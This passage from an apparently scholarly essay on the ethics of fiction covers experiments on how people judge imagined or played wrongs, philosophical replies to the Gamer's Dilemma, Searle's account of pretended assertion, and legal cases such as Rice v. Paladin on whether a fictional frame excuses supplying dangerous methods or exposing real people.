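However, participants in Sabo and Giner-Sorolla's experiments rated the act and the person in the same questionnaire, and the two ratings were closely related. Some participants may have rated Sam lower because they thought the act was wrong, rather than judging the act wrong because they thought badly of Sam. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by giving people independent evidence about Sam's character, for instance that he plays the game only because he reviews games for a living.

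### A police interview shown as real and as drama

Thompson and colleagues asked how viewers respond to a wrongdoer on the screen, rather than how people judge someone like Sam for what he imagined, watched or played. They used a 25-minute edit of a real police interview held in Canada in February 2010. A detective, Jim Smyth, calmly presents one piece of evidence after another to Russell Williams, a senior air force officer, until Williams confesses to murder. The video shows only a bare interview room, with no pictures of the victims or crime scenes.

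Forty-four people watched the video knowing it was real. The researchers told the others that it came from a web series whose actors improvised in front of fixed cameras, and gave them a false list of credits. Forty-two of the people told this believed it. Everyone then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7, including how much they identified with Williams, which means sharing his point of view and feelings as if the events were happening to them.

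| Response to Williams | Shown as real | Believed to be acted | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 2.87 | 3.36 | 0.039 |
| Moral approval | 3.53 | 3.60 | 0.841 |
| Disgust | 5.42 | 5.55 | 0.747 |
| Anger | 4.38 | 4.81 | 0.281 |
| Murder due to his own personality | 6.00 | 5.81 | 0.413 |

Viewers who thought Williams was a character played by an actor identified with him more (d = 0.43), though identification was still low. They were no more approving of him, no less disgusted or angry, and no more inclined to blame the murders on his circumstances. Thompson and colleagues had predicted that fiction would let people take a more detached and balanced view of why he killed, but found no evidence of this.

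Two other results fit the rise in identification. Viewers who believed the video was acted thought it more acceptable to identify with a fictional murderer than with a real one (4.38 against 3.83), whereas those who knew it was real made no distinction. Viewers who thought it was acted also identified more with Williams the more absorbed they felt in the film, and absorption accounted for about 39% of the variation in their identification, compared with 7% in the other group. This might mean that people who think a killer is invented allow themselves to be drawn in, but since the experimenters did not control absorption, people who warmed to Williams may have found the film more absorbing as a result.

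Another 37 people heard the story about the web series but did not believe it. Thompson and colleagues left them out of the main comparison and recruited replacements. This is understandable, because someone who thinks a video is real cannot show how people respond to fiction. But the experimenters filtered only one of the two groups. People who accept a doubtful story about improvising actors may also be more trusting or sympathetic than average, and that alone could make them identify more with a murderer.

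The doubters' own answers make this a serious possibility. They were as convinced as the first group that the video was real, yet their identification with Williams averaged 3.11, about halfway between the two groups in the table. Including them with the believers brings the average for everyone who heard the web-series story to about 3.24. Judging from the published averages and spreads, the difference from the first group would then fall just short of significance (p ≈ 0.08). Even the believers averaged only 49.6 when asked to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they had thought the video was fictional while watching it.

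Thompson and colleagues compared the groups on 20 outcomes. With that many comparisons, about one would normally be significant by chance, and the difference in identification only narrowly passed the usual 0.05 threshold. They acknowledge this risk, and that their study was large enough to detect only fairly strong effects. It could have missed a modest reduction in anger or disgust, although the believers' averages for both were slightly higher.

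Using a single video causes a different problem. A real police interview is slow and makes poor drama, and viewers who thought it was acted enjoyed it less and paid less attention. Williams's crimes were also extremely serious, and Thompson and colleagues suggest that this may be why viewers gave him so little leniency. They misreport Sabo and Giner-Sorolla as having already found that only mild wrongs get a pass. Sabo and Giner-Sorolla compared kinds of wrong and did not test how severe a wrong had to be to lose its pass. Sabo's early experiment even found a sizeable pass for violent acts that included running someone over on purpose, though it went to people who watched or played at violence, not to the violent characters.

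### Players and makers

Researchers have most directly studied players of violent games. In 2009 the philosopher Morgan Luck posed what is now called the Gamer's Dilemma. Players who commit virtual murder seem to do nothing wrong, while players who commit virtual child molestation seem to do something very wrong, although neither has a real victim. Whether this distinction is justified is a philosophical question, but the dilemma also assumes that people make it. In *An empirical investigation of the Gamer's Dilemma*, Formosa, Montefiore and colleagues (2024) noted that nobody had tested this assumption and designed an experimental survey to do so. *Extending the Gamer's Dilemma* compares fictional murder with fictional sexual assault in other media, and examines whether people's judgments depend on how much a medium shows and how much control it gives the audience.

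These surveys cover molestation and assault, which are among the worst harms there are. Sabo and Giner-Sorolla deliberately limited their impure acts to ones without victims. If people refuse to excuse players who enact molestation or assault, then victimless taboos are not the only acts that a fictional setting fails to excuse. People may refuse because they suspect that anyone who enjoys a virtual assault enjoys the idea of a real one. That explanation failed in the case of the frozen chicken but could still be right here.

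How people judge authors and actors is less clear. In Sabo's stories, the closest character to an author is someone who imagines a crime, and people excused imagining harm less than watching or playing it. But an author also publishes the work, often for money, and an actor performs what someone else wrote. A reader might excuse a private daydream about fraud but blame a novelist for publishing it in detail, or the reverse.

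People also judge artists for what they do in real life. PsyPost's *Sexual assault accusations trigger stronger calls for artistic censorship than murder* describes experiments in which participants learned that an artist stood accused of a crime. After an accusation of sexual assault, the average value they put on the artwork fell from about $19,928 to $9,680, a larger fall than after an accusation of murder. They were also more willing to limit public or financial support for the work, although they did not like it significantly less than work by artists accused of other crimes. Their views of how wrong or harmful the crimes were did not explain the pattern. The crimes were presented as real, so the experiments are weak evidence about the fictive pass. But they do show that people may want to restrict a work for reasons other than how bad they think the wrong is, which could also have been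 true of the retailers who withdrew *Grand Theft Auto*.

### Sympathy, blame and the verdict on the act

The fictive pass mostly reduces blame, and it applies to the person who imagines, watches or plays out the act. A change in the wording of Sabo and Giner-Sorolla's questions helps to show this. In the third experiment, people who had read about Sam's video game answered questions such as "Is this action immoral?", and some could have taken "this" to mean shouting at a girlfriend. The fourth experiment used the same stories but asked specifically about imagining the act, watching it or doing it in a game. Average condemnation of fictional harm was 3.39 with the old wording and 2.61 with the new. The experiment in the supplement also used the clearer questions, and its average was lower still, at 2.25. Different people took part each time, so the comparison is not exact, but the most likely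 explanation is that some participants in the third experiment were judging the shouting itself and saw no reason to judge it leniently.

People's willingness to punish changed in the same way. In the fourth experiment, it averaged 4.48 for someone who really did harm and 1.73, near the bottom of the scale, for someone who only imagined, watched or played it.

Fiction may also make people more sympathetic to a wrongdoer in the story, but the evidence is one modest difference between two groups who watched the same video. Viewers who thought Williams was invented still condemned his murders as firmly as those who thought he was real. Similarly, Campbell and colleagues found that readers of short stories would not accept that a harmful act was all right even when the author said so.

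People revise their verdict on an act when they imagine different facts. *Imaginative Thought*, a 2026 review, describes participants who tried to think of circumstances that would make someone's treatment of a Muslim passenger acceptable. They supposed, for example, that the passenger had been rude or threatening. They rarely said the task was impossible, but they also rarely imagined a world with very different moral norms. Learning that a scene is fictional is a reason to excuse Sam for playing the game, because nobody was really shouted at. But it does not change the facts within the scene, so the character he controls still has no good reason to shout.

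## Whether it can be wrong to enjoy a fictional wrong

People readily excuse Sam for shouting at a girlfriend who exists only in a video game, but they could be mistaken. Players who defend themselves usually say that it's only a game. Rouillé (2024), in *Ludic resistance*, sums up the reasoning as "no victim, no crime". Spelled out, the argument is:

1. An act is wrong only if it has a victim.
2. Acts within a fiction have no real victims.
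3. So nothing that anyone does within a fiction is wrong.

The argument is about whether Sam does wrong by playing and enjoying the game, not about the character he controls.

### Whether a wrong needs a victim

The second premise is true of ordinary games, though philosophers have found exceptions. *Double-Standard Moralism* (Cecchinato, 2023) discusses Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*, in which a boy wins a series of battles he believes are simulated, then learns that he was commanding real forces against living enemies. Cecchinato also imagines a game linked to a populated planet, where someone dies whenever a character dies in the game. Players who know about the planet obviously ought to stop shooting. Defenders of the argument can accept this, because these players have real victims and Sam doesn't. Whether stories harm people less directly is a separate question.

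The first premise is much weaker. In *The Ethics of Singing Along* (2013), the philosopher Aaron Smuts describes someone who slips in a supermarket and tears open a cheek on the edge of a shelf. Most of the crowd that gathers secretly enjoys the sight. The injured person never finds out, so the onlookers' pleasure does little or no further harm, but it is still bad. In another of Smuts's examples, nobody is actually hurt. A man takes malicious pleasure in news of a disfiguring car crash, and his pleasure is no better because the news turns out to be false.

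Cecchinato gives the example of a player who is tricked into thinking a game is real and keeps attacking people in it. He hurts nobody, but many would blame him as much as a real attacker, since only luck separates them.

These examples refute the premise as stated, but Sam has a better defence. The man with the newspaper and the deceived player both believe that somebody is suffering, whereas Sam knows that nobody is and may not want anybody to. Smuts's examples also concern what is bad, which is not quite the same as what is wrong. If someone feels a nasty pleasure involuntarily, the pleasure may be bad even though feeling it isn't something they did.

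### The gamer's dilemma

Many people who accept the no-victim argument for virtual murder reject it for virtual child abuse, which is the conflict behind Luck's dilemma. In *The gamer's dilemma* (2009), he asks whether anyone who thinks a virtual murder no more unethical than taking a pawn in chess should think the same of virtual child abuse. In later work, Luck presents the dilemma as three claims that cannot all be true:

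1. Virtual murder is permissible.
2. Virtual murder and virtual child abuse do not differ in any way that matters to whether they are permissible.
3. Virtual child abuse is impermissible.

Luck grants that some players do nothing wrong, such as an official who plays such a game to recommend a rating, so the claims should be limited to ordinary players, for instance those who treat the wrongdoing lightly. He also thinks the puzzle extends beyond these two crimes and beyond games. Players of *Skyrim* readily rob innocent characters, but a game that let them shout homophobic insults at gay characters would cause an outcry. People sing along cheerfully to the Beatles' "Maxwell's Silver Hammer", which is about a serial killer, but would not if it were about a child abuser.

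Most philosophers have tried to reject the second claim by finding a relevant difference. *Framing the Gamer's Dilemma* (Hemmingsen, 2024) surveys these attempts. In one of the earliest, Christopher Bartel argues that virtual child abuse always involves child pornography, which is wrong on independent grounds, whereas virtual murder does not. But his argument depends on the game showing the abuse. A game could instead report it in one line of text, and few people would think that this made it acceptable to play for fun.

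Stephanie Patridge looks instead at what a game means in a particular society. Some representations recall long and systematic injustice, and players cannot remove that meaning by insisting that they are only playing. A virtual murder has this kind of meaning if, for example, the game invites players to kill people of one race, but many virtual murders do not. Virtual child abuse always has it, because it always involves an adult's power over a child. This view also explains why people object to some murders in games. It is less clear whom a player wrongs by playing alone in private, where nobody else is exposed to the game's meaning.

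Luck (2022) proposes that some wrongs are too grave to treat lightly even in fiction. Audiences enjoy murder mysteries as light entertainment but would not enjoy a child abuse mystery that way. Montefiore and Formosa respond to this proposal in *Crossing the Fictional Line* (2023), where they write of a "paradox of fictionally going too far". An obvious difficulty with Luck's proposal is that murder is about as grave as a wrong can be. If "grave" just means that people won't treat the wrong lightly, the proposal restates the puzzle.

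Coghlan and Cox (2023), in *Between death and suffering*, propose that the difference lies in the kind of harm. Death deprives its victims of the life they would have had, whereas child abuse necessarily creates profound suffering. This explanation fits a clean shot from a distance, but many game characters die slowly and in agony. It also doesn't fit Luck's wider examples, because an insult causes less suffering than many murders do.

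Cecchinato thinks the difference between virtual murder and virtual sexual abuse lies in fantasy. In his sense, to fantasise about something is to imagine it extensively, as part of one's own life, and with desire or approval. Players who shoot pedestrians are rarely fantasising about murder, but it is hard to see why anyone would seek out virtual sexual abuse except to fantasise about it. He accepts that a psychologist who plays such a game only to study it therefore does nothing particularly wrong, while a player who uses an ordinary shooting game to enact his daydreams of murder does something wrong. However, some players might find virtual abuse merely funny, without imagining it as part of their own lives. Cecchinato's account doesn't obviously condemn them, though most people would.

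Rouillé accepts the second claim, so he needs a different explanation for why people recoil, and he draws it from imaginative resistance. A reader of the Giselda sentence can attribute the verdict to a narrator and disagree with him, but a player has no narrator to disagree with, because she performs the act herself through her character. She can refuse only by ceasing to play, which Rouillé calls "ludic resistance". He thinks it occurs when a role requires the player to dominate, that is, to commit a wrong that presupposes the inferiority of a whole group. Murder does not presuppose this, since equals often murder each other.

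One might object that strategy games let players conquer and enslave whole peoples, and few resist. Rouillé could answer that identification comes in degrees, and that players who move armies around a map identify very little with the soldiers. A more serious problem is that one person's refusal to play doesn't show that those who do play are doing wrong. Rouillé partly accepts this, since he thinks people should direct their indignation less at players than at the design of a game that makes abuse fun.

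In a more recent reply, *Integrity and the Gamer's Dilemma*, Coghlan (2025) turns to virtue ethics, particularly players' integrity and the repugnance they can feel towards themselves. The most worrying player is presumably one who feels no such repugnance, and a virtue ethicist would have to call that absence itself a fault.

### Treating both alike

If none of these differences is convincing, virtual murder and virtual abuse are either both wrong or both permissible. John Tillson argues in *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?* that virtual murder is wrong too. According to Hemmingsen, he suggests that people fail to see this because they are used to simulated violence. He also suggests that a taboo may make virtual abuse seem worse than it is. Hemmingsen finds that some students instead permit both without hesitation, reasoning that nobody gets hurt.

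Others think that both acts are sometimes wrong, but disagree about when. Ali's *A new solution to the gamer's dilemma* (2015) argues that it depends on the context in which a game presents them. Erick Ramirez's *How to (dis)solve the Gamer's Dilemma* (2020) argues that it depends on whether the simulation feels real to the player, whatever it depicts. Ulbricht's *A Kantian response to the Gamer's Dilemma* (2023) condemns players who imagine that the crime is real, so that they are in effect trying to commit it. All three have to accept that somebody could play at child abuse innocently, which is much easier to accept of the ratings official than of a player who does it for amusement.

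People's reactions to these games may also not be moral judgments at all. Montefiore and Formosa argued in 2022 that players usually shoot villains who deserve it, and that their tolerance has spread by convention to killings that nobody could justify. If so, the feeling that virtual murder is fine reflects the history of games. The survey by Formosa and colleagues also casts some doubt on that feeling, because participants thought virtual abuse was worse than virtual murder but did not think virtual murder was fine.

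Luck replies that showing an intuition is unreliable doesn't show that it is false. If only the intuition about murder were unreliable, people could keep the other two claims and conclude that virtual murder is wrong. But if convention also explains the intuition about abuse, they lose their reason for keeping that intuition too, and know only that the two acts should be treated alike.

### Enjoyment that is bad in itself

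Smuts gives an account of what could be wrong with a player's enjoyment even if it has no effects. His main example is "Mind of a Lunatic", a 1990 song by the Houston rap group Geto Boys, in which the members boast of rape and murder. He hears the song partly as horror fiction and partly as a comment on how white America sees young black men, and he doesn't think it endorses rape or murder. He worries about listeners who sing along. They take on the singer's persona, imagine doing what the words describe, and sometimes enjoy it.

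To show that such enjoyment is bad in itself, Smuts imagines two worlds, each with a single survivor of a nuclear war. One survivor likes to imagine cats playing with rubber bands on sunny windowsills, and the other likes to imagine torturing children. Neither can ever affect anyone else. Smuts thinks we should still prefer to create the first world, and that the only possible reason is that the second survivor enjoys evil.

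By itself, the comparison shows only that the first world is better, which would be true even if gentle thoughts were good and cruel ones were neutral. Smuts's other thought experiment, which he takes from the philosopher G. E. Moore, avoids this problem. Moore imagined a universe containing nothing but minds absorbed in cruel thoughts, and judged it worse than no universe.

But Moore's minds are entirely cruel, and the second survivor probably wishes that there were children to torture. Fans of horror films rarely wish for such things. The philosopher Christopher Cherry distinguished "surrogate" fantasies, which stand in for something the person would like to do, from "autonomous" ones, which the person does not want to come true. Smuts replies that the pleasure is bad in both cases because it is pleasure in suffering, and believing that the suffering is unreal shouldn't be enough to stop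 it from being bad. He exempts cartoons because Wile E. Coyote recovers from every fall and so doesn't really suffer even in the story.

Smuts admits that enjoying fictional suffering seems far less bad than enjoying real suffering, and that he has not explained why. This is a large gap, because if the reality of the suffering matters as little as he suggests, the two pleasures should be almost equally bad. His account also does not help with the gamer's dilemma, since murder victims in realistic games suffer too.

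### Enjoyment that carries over

On a rival view, enjoying a fictional wrong is wrong only if it affects or reflects a person's attitudes to the real world. Brandon Cooke holds, in Cecchinato's summary, that such enjoyment is wrong only when it leads someone to embrace a blameworthy belief or attitude in real life. His reason, quoted in Shim and Liao's *Ethics and Imagination*, is that even if it is sometimes wrong to take pleasure in imagining something, nothing follows about imagining it as fiction. Hazlett's *How to defend response moralism* (2009) had already argued that emotional responses to fiction can be morally judged only insofar as they are responses to real people and events. Smuts objects that Hazlett gives no good reason to confine morality to our dealings with people, a limit that would exclude animals.

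A story may change what someone thinks of real people, or their enjoyment of it may show what they already thought. Berys Gaut gives an example of the second, a man absorbed in fantasies of rape. The women he imagines are invented, but Gaut argues that he imagines them as women, and so expresses an attitude towards women in general. On this view, his fantasies can be objectionable even if they don't make him any worse. In *On the Ethics of Imagination and Ethical-Aesthetic Value Interaction in Fiction*, Clavel-Vázquez makes a related argument that the ethical value of fictional works comes only from attitudes that belong to actual people.

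This approach explains more than Smuts's does. It condemns the lonely survivor, if he really would like to torture someone, without condemning the horror fan. It also fits the common suspicion that a taste for virtual abuse reveals a real desire, although that suspicion may be false of any particular player.

### Norms that continue and norms that stop

The underlying question in this dispute is whether fiction has its own standards. In *Apt Imaginings* (2020), Jonathan Gilmore uses the term *normative continuity* for the view that the same norms govern our responses to fiction and to reality. *Normative discontinuity* is the view that the norms differ, so that some of those we live by don't apply to our responses to fiction.

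Gilmore defends discontinuity, mostly for norms about which responses fit their object. In *Reply to Abell's and Currie's comments on Gilmore's Apt Imaginings* (2022), he points out that *Crime and Punishment* introduces its hero as remarkably handsome and the pawnbroker as a dried-up old woman with spiteful little eyes. Readers take sides accordingly. Judging real people by their looks would be prejudice, but this response to the novel is apt because the novel is designed to produce it. Gilmore thinks standards depend on what an activity is for. Someone who imagines two jobs to choose between them needs to respond to the facts, whereas someone reading for pleasure often doesn't.

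An apt response to fiction can still be immoral. Cecchinato mentions a game, announced in 2019 but never released, that rewarded players for rape. Players who enjoyed it would have responded as its developer intended, but that would hardly have excused them. He therefore looks for a separate argument that moral norms change in fiction, and distinguishes two versions of this discontinuity. In the strong version, no moral norms apply to responses to fiction. He defends a moderate version, in which they apply but are more permissive.

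Cecchinato argues that different norms apply to real and simulated killing because real killings have consequences that simulated ones lack. When Ender learns that his battles were real, he is rightly overwhelmed with guilt. If the same norms applied to both kinds of killing, the discovery should have made no moral difference to him. Cecchinato adds that if we would rather an evil happened in fiction than in life, the two do not have the same moral standing.

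This supplies the explanation that Smuts left out, at least for actions, but it works less well for feelings. Cheering for a real gangster in a documentary does no more damage than cheering for Tony Soprano, the mobster in the television series *The Sopranos*, yet it seems worse. The difference must be that the real gangster's victims actually suffered.

Cecchinato also reconciles discontinuity with Walton's remark that he judges characters by his real-life moral standards. Walton judges from within the story, whereas discontinuity concerns how an audience outside it should respond. Readers can therefore reject the verdict on Giselda and still do nothing wrong by enjoying a novel about her.

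### Three hard cases

Viewers who want Tony Soprano to get away with murder may enjoy his cunning rather than the murder, or may simply want the series to go on. Even Smuts has little to object to in those cases. Gilmore thinks that viewers sometimes go further and temporarily adopt the villain's values. Cecchinato asks why they should let themselves do this. Cooke thinks they should worry only if they keep those values after the episode ends. This seems to happen occasionally. Smuts mentions a cobbler in Brooklyn who kept a small shrine to *Scarface*, even though the film does not idealise the drug smuggler it is about.

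Suppose a man daydreams about beating up a colleague, with no intention of doing it. He can't say that his fantasy is about nobody. Cherry thought such a fantasy slightly harms the person it is about, though this harm is very different from that of the deed. Smuts doubts that people are any worse off because of what others secretly enjoy. Hazlett's account can condemn the daydream even if it doesn't harm the colleague, because it is still a response to her. This would be true even if he gave her a different name in the daydream, since he would still be thinking of her. By contrast, Shim and Liao cite George Sher, who argues that morality does not govern private thoughts at all.

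A novelist who writes a cruel scene to condemn cruelty is in much the same position as Luck's ratings official. She has to imagine the act in detail, but she neither approves of it nor treats it lightly, so these accounts give no reason to blame her for her attitude. Her readers may still relish the scene, as some of De Palma's audience relished *Scarface*. Another writer might produce the same scene word for word while relishing every line. The two writers would differ morally under accounts of wrongful enjoyment, but any usable content in the scene would be the same.

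## What a story can do outside the story

### Pretended assertion

A novelist can write "It is raining in Dublin" on a dry day without lying. In conversation, the same sentence would be a lie or a mistake, although the words mean the same thing. Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, explains the difference by proposing that the novelist only pretends to assert the sentence.

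He compares a report by Eileen Shanahan in the *New York Times* with the opening of Iris Murdoch's novel *The Red and the Green*, in which a young officer potters in a Dublin garden in 1916. Shanahan makes an assertion, which commits her to the truth of what she writes. She must also believe it, be able to give evidence for it, and not be telling her readers something obvious. If she falls short, she has lied, made a mistake or wasted their time. None of this applies to Murdoch, who hasn't got anything wrong if no such officer existed.

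Murdoch isn't deceiving anybody either. Searle distinguishes pretending to be President Nixon to get past the Secret Service from pretending to be him in charades, and he thinks novelists pretend the way charades players do. Authors and readers share conventions that suspend the usual commitments without changing what the words mean. García-Carpintero, who treats storytelling as a speech act in its own right, would give a different description of what Murdoch is doing, but he can agree that she isn't vouching for the officer.

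Searle also explains how people can pretend to assert something. People often pretend to do a larger thing by really doing a smaller one. Children who pretend to drive a parked car really turn the steering wheel, and a novelist pretends to make assertions by really writing sentences. The sentences can be identical to ones in a newspaper, and Searle thinks nothing in a text by itself makes it fiction.

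Some of what a novelist writes isn't pretence. Murdoch refers to the real Dublin, and Searle takes the remark about happy families at the start of *Anna Karenina* to be Tolstoy's own assertion. Searle tests what an author is committed to by asking what would count as a mistake. Conan Doyle made no mistake by writing about a detective who never lived, but it would have been a mistake to send Holmes from Baker Street to Paddington by an impossible route. Searle thinks playwrights pretend even less, because the text of a play consists mostly of genuine instructions to the actors, like a recipe for a cake.

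### Which wrongs a fictional frame removes

Searle was not writing about ethics, but his account suggests an argument about what a writer can and can't excuse by calling a text a story:

1. Some things that people do with words are wrong only because the speaker means them, or wants someone to think so. A liar vouches for something she believes is false, and someone who makes a threat presents harm as something he will really do.
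2. An author who uses a fictional frame that her audience recognises does not vouch for her sentences or present them as her plans.
3. So a fictional frame can remove the wrong in what would otherwise be a lie or a threat.
4. Other things that people do with words are wrong because of what the words let someone else do or find out. Examples are giving a working method to someone who will use it to hurt people, and publishing a private person's address.
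5. A reader can use the method or the address whether or not the author vouched for it.
6. So a fictional frame does not by itself remove the wrong in supplying a dangerous method or exposing a private person.

Fictional framing works only if the audience recognises it. Suppose a man sends his ex-wife a "short story" in which a woman with her name and address dies on her next birthday. He has probably threatened her, because she has good reason to think he means it.

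The argument shows only that if it would be wrong to give someone a text on its own, putting a story around it isn't enough to make it right. It doesn't show that any particular method should be left out of a novel, since most methods are harmless and many dangerous ones become harmless in the vague form that novelists give them. A story could still help indirectly by changing who reads the text, because people who pick up a thriller are less likely to want to use the method than people who pick up a manual. But this difference disappears if the only reader is the person who asked for the text.

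Someone might object that supplying a method is also wrong only because of what the supplier intends. A chemistry teacher and a poisoner's accomplice might explain the same reaction in the same words. But intending to help a poisoner is different from intending to assert something. The accomplice could write the instructions into a short story without vouching for any of it and still intend the poison to work. A fictional frame removes the writer's commitment to truth but doesn't change the writer's purpose. The frame may be good evidence about that purpose, because most people who write stories want to entertain.

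### An atomic bomb in a magazine

In March 1944, while the United States was secretly building an atomic bomb, the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* published a story about one. In Cleve Cartmill's "Deadline", an agent of the "Seilla" ("Allies" backwards) lands behind the lines of the "Sixa" ("Axis" backwards) to destroy their uranium-235 bomb. On 8 March, Arthur Riley of the Counter-Intelligence Corps went unannounced to the office of the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, according to the science fiction history site Flying Cars and Food Pills. Cartmill told investigators that he had taken most of the technical material directly from Campbell's letters and the rest from general knowledge, according to a report quoted by the Lynceans. The inquiry eventually drew in other writers, including Robert Heinlein and Isaac Asimov.

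The investigators wanted to know whether Campbell or Cartmill had seen secret information, and the war between the Seilla and the Sixa being obviously fictional did not settle that. They found no sign that either man had. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog points out that scientists had discovered fission in 1939 and were discussing chain reactions publicly within months. *The Last Secret*, from Flying Cars and Food Pills, adds that the possibility of a uranium bomb had been in the technical literature for years. Cartmill's defence was therefore that his material was already public, which would have been just as relevant if he had written an article.

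### A murder manual with an invented author

In 1983 Paladin Press, a mail-order publisher, published *Hit Man*, a manual on murder for hire. Its author, "Rex Feral", writes as an experienced professional killer and advises readers to look for ideas in crime fiction, among other sources. According to MTSU's *Hit Man Manual*, some people believe that Feral was a Florida woman who originally wrote the book as a crime novel. If so, the narrator is probably a fictional character, like Dr Watson, and the author was pretending to be someone else making assertions, as Searle thinks Conan Doyle did.

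James Perry bought a copy of *Hit Man*, a murder manual published under the pseudonym Rex Feral. In 1993 Lawrence Horn hired Perry to kill Horn's ex-wife, Mildred, and their disabled eight-year-old son, Trevor, because Horn expected to inherit the $2 million Trevor had received for his injuries. Perry killed them both, along with Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders. Cohen (1997) reports in *Murder by the Book* that prosecutors showed Perry had followed at least 20 of the manual's instructions. Perry could use the instructions whether or not Rex Feral had ever killed anyone.

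When the victims' families sued, Paladin conceded, for the purposes of its defence, that it had intended criminals to use the book to commit murder for hire and that it had assisted Perry. It argued that the First Amendment still protected it, and the district court agreed. The Fourth Circuit reversed that decision in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997).

The courts disagreed over *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, a 1969 case in which the Supreme Court protected people who advocate breaking the law, unless they are inciting others to do so imminently. The district court had taken this to cover a book that "merely teaches" murder. The appeal judges replied that *Brandenburg* protects only "mere abstract teaching", such as teaching that violence is morally justified, and that detailed instructions assist the crime. Their distinction between opinions and instructions is similar to the one between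 attitudes and usable content. Paladin's catalogue had described the book as "For academic study only!", but the judges thought a jury could easily take this as sarcasm. They also thought a jury could reject Paladin's claim that law-abiding people found the book entertaining.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reported. The families settled with Paladin's insurers, and Paladin agreed to stop selling the book. In a later case in Oregon, Paladin made no such concessions, but the court allowed the suit to proceed because the book's content and marketing made the publisher's intention clear.

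The Florida woman would almost certainly have been legally safe if she had published her novel instead. Broadcasters and publishers had warned the Fourth Circuit that they would be sued every time somebody copied a crime from a film. The judges answered that the context of almost any film, book or song would show that its makers did not mean to help criminals. A fictional frame therefore protects authors legally mainly because it is evidence of their purpose. This is compatible with the argument above, because the judges did not suggest that a murderer would find instructions less useful in a novel. Paladin's concessions would have been just as damaging if it had sold the novel to the same customers with the same intention.

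Judges also have reasons to require bad intent that don't apply to a writer deciding what to include. The Fourth Circuit worried that if publishers were liable for every misuse they could foresee, they would stop publishing useful books. A novelist who expects one reader in a million to use the poison recipe in her book therefore faces little legal risk under the ruling, but she still has to decide whether to include it.

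### Teaching someone whose plans are known

The same court considered instructions again in *United States v. Arthur*, described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fourth Circuit (2-1) Upholds Ban on Teaching Any Person How to Make* (2025). Arthur sold manuals and training in combat and improvised explosives. An informant said that federal agents had been to his house and would probably return, and Arthur spent three hours teaching him to prepare for them. The judges voted two to one to uphold a law against teaching someone to make explosives while knowing that the person intends to use the lesson for a violent federal crime.

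Paladin had conceded that it wanted to help criminals, but this law requires only that a teacher know what the pupil wants to do. The majority compared the lesson to handing over the explosives. They added that the law apparently wouldn't apply to someone who published instructions for a broad audience and only later learned of one reader's plans.

A fictional frame would presumably do little to help a defendant in Arthur's position. If the informant had explained his plans and then asked for the lesson as a short story, Arthur would have known just as well what the informant wanted it for. Many of the reasons for trusting novelists depend on them writing for strangers, most of whom only want to read a novel.

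Judge Roger Gregory, dissenting, pointed out that the information was already public. He cited a 1997 Justice Department report, which acknowledged that people could easily find bomb-making instructions in reference books, in the underground press and on the internet. In his view, silencing one speaker burdens that speaker without stopping the listener from finding the information elsewhere. He also thought knowledge of a listener's plans was too easy to prove. A professor who received a menacing letter before a lecture on combustion might cancel it rather than risk prosecution.

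Gregory's point about public information is serious, and it cleared "Deadline", but it doesn't depend on the work being fiction. How much a text adds by including a method depends on how hard the method is to find elsewhere, whether the text is a novel or a manual. Information can also be public without being easy to use, so a writer who makes it usable gives the reader something new even if every fact came from a library. Much of what Perry needed was presumably available somewhere in 1993, but *Hit Man* collected it, put it in order and explained it to a beginner.

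### A classmate's name

In the 1990s, the Michigan student Jake Baker posted violent sexual stories to an internet newsgroup. In one, he used a real classmate's name for a woman who is tortured and murdered. Federal prosecutors charged him under a law against sending threats across state or national borders. An FBI agent's affidavit had cited the story, but the indictment relied on emails between Baker and a man in Canada, as the edited opinion published by Harvard shows. The district judge, Avern Cohn, dismissed the case because he considered the emails hyperbole and not "true threats", according to RCFP's *Appeals court affirms dismissal charges over violent e mail*. In 1997 Chief Judge Martin, writing for a divided court, upheld the dismissal in *United States v. Alkhabaz*, which uses Baker's legal name. The majority thought that a threat has to be an attempt to intimidate someone, and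 that two men sharing fantasies in private were not attempting that.

Their reasoning fits the claim that a threat depends on how the speaker presents his words. But much of the public attention to the case focused on the classmate's name. A name in a story can refer to something real, as Murdoch's "Dublin" does, so anyone who knew the student and came across the story was reading about her. This would have been true even if Baker had wished her no harm. Prosecutors charged him with making threats, so the courts never had to decide whether he had wronged her by using her name.

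Novelists do put real people in their books, and a satirist who makes a prime minister look ridiculous in an invented scene exposes nothing private. But Baker's classmate was a private person, and he could have protected her by choosing another name. Readers who didn't know her would probably have lost nothing.

### Invented children and real ones

A similar distinction appears in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on sexual images that appeared to show children, including computer-generated images and films with young-looking adult actors. The Court had earlier allowed states to outlaw child pornography because making it involves abusing a child, and it found that this reason did not apply when no real child was involved. The government argued that such images might encourage abusers, but the majority considered the connection too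 indirect. The ruling left in place a separate provision on altered photographs of identifiable children, which nobody had challenged. The majority observed that those pictures affect the interests of real children.

A real child, unlike an invented one, has privacy to lose. If someone alters her photograph, calling the result a fantasy makes no difference to her.

American law has become stricter since then. In 2003 Congress outlawed obscene images of children, including drawings and computer-generated pictures of children who do not exist, which it could do because the Constitution does not protect obscenity. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man for possessing obscene AI-generated images at home, but let charges of producing and distributing them proceed. The government appealed the dismissal. Also in 2025, the Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish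 intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic images made with AI.

Image generators also complicate the reasoning of 2002. An artist can draw an imaginary child without using anyone's picture, but a program may have been trained on photographs of real children, including photographs of abuse. If so, it is not obvious that the image was made without involving a real child.

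### Whether readers discount fiction

Evidence on persuasion suggests that fiction can influence readers outside the story even though they know it isn't true. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard pooled the results of experiments that compared people who had encountered a narrative with people who had not. They measured how strongly exposure was related to agreement with the narrative.

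| Outcome | Studies | Participants | Correlation (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 37 | 7,376 | 0.17 |
| Attitudes | 40 | 7,132 | 0.19 |
| Intentions | 28 | 5,211 | 0.17 |
| Behaviour | 5 | 978 | 0.23 |

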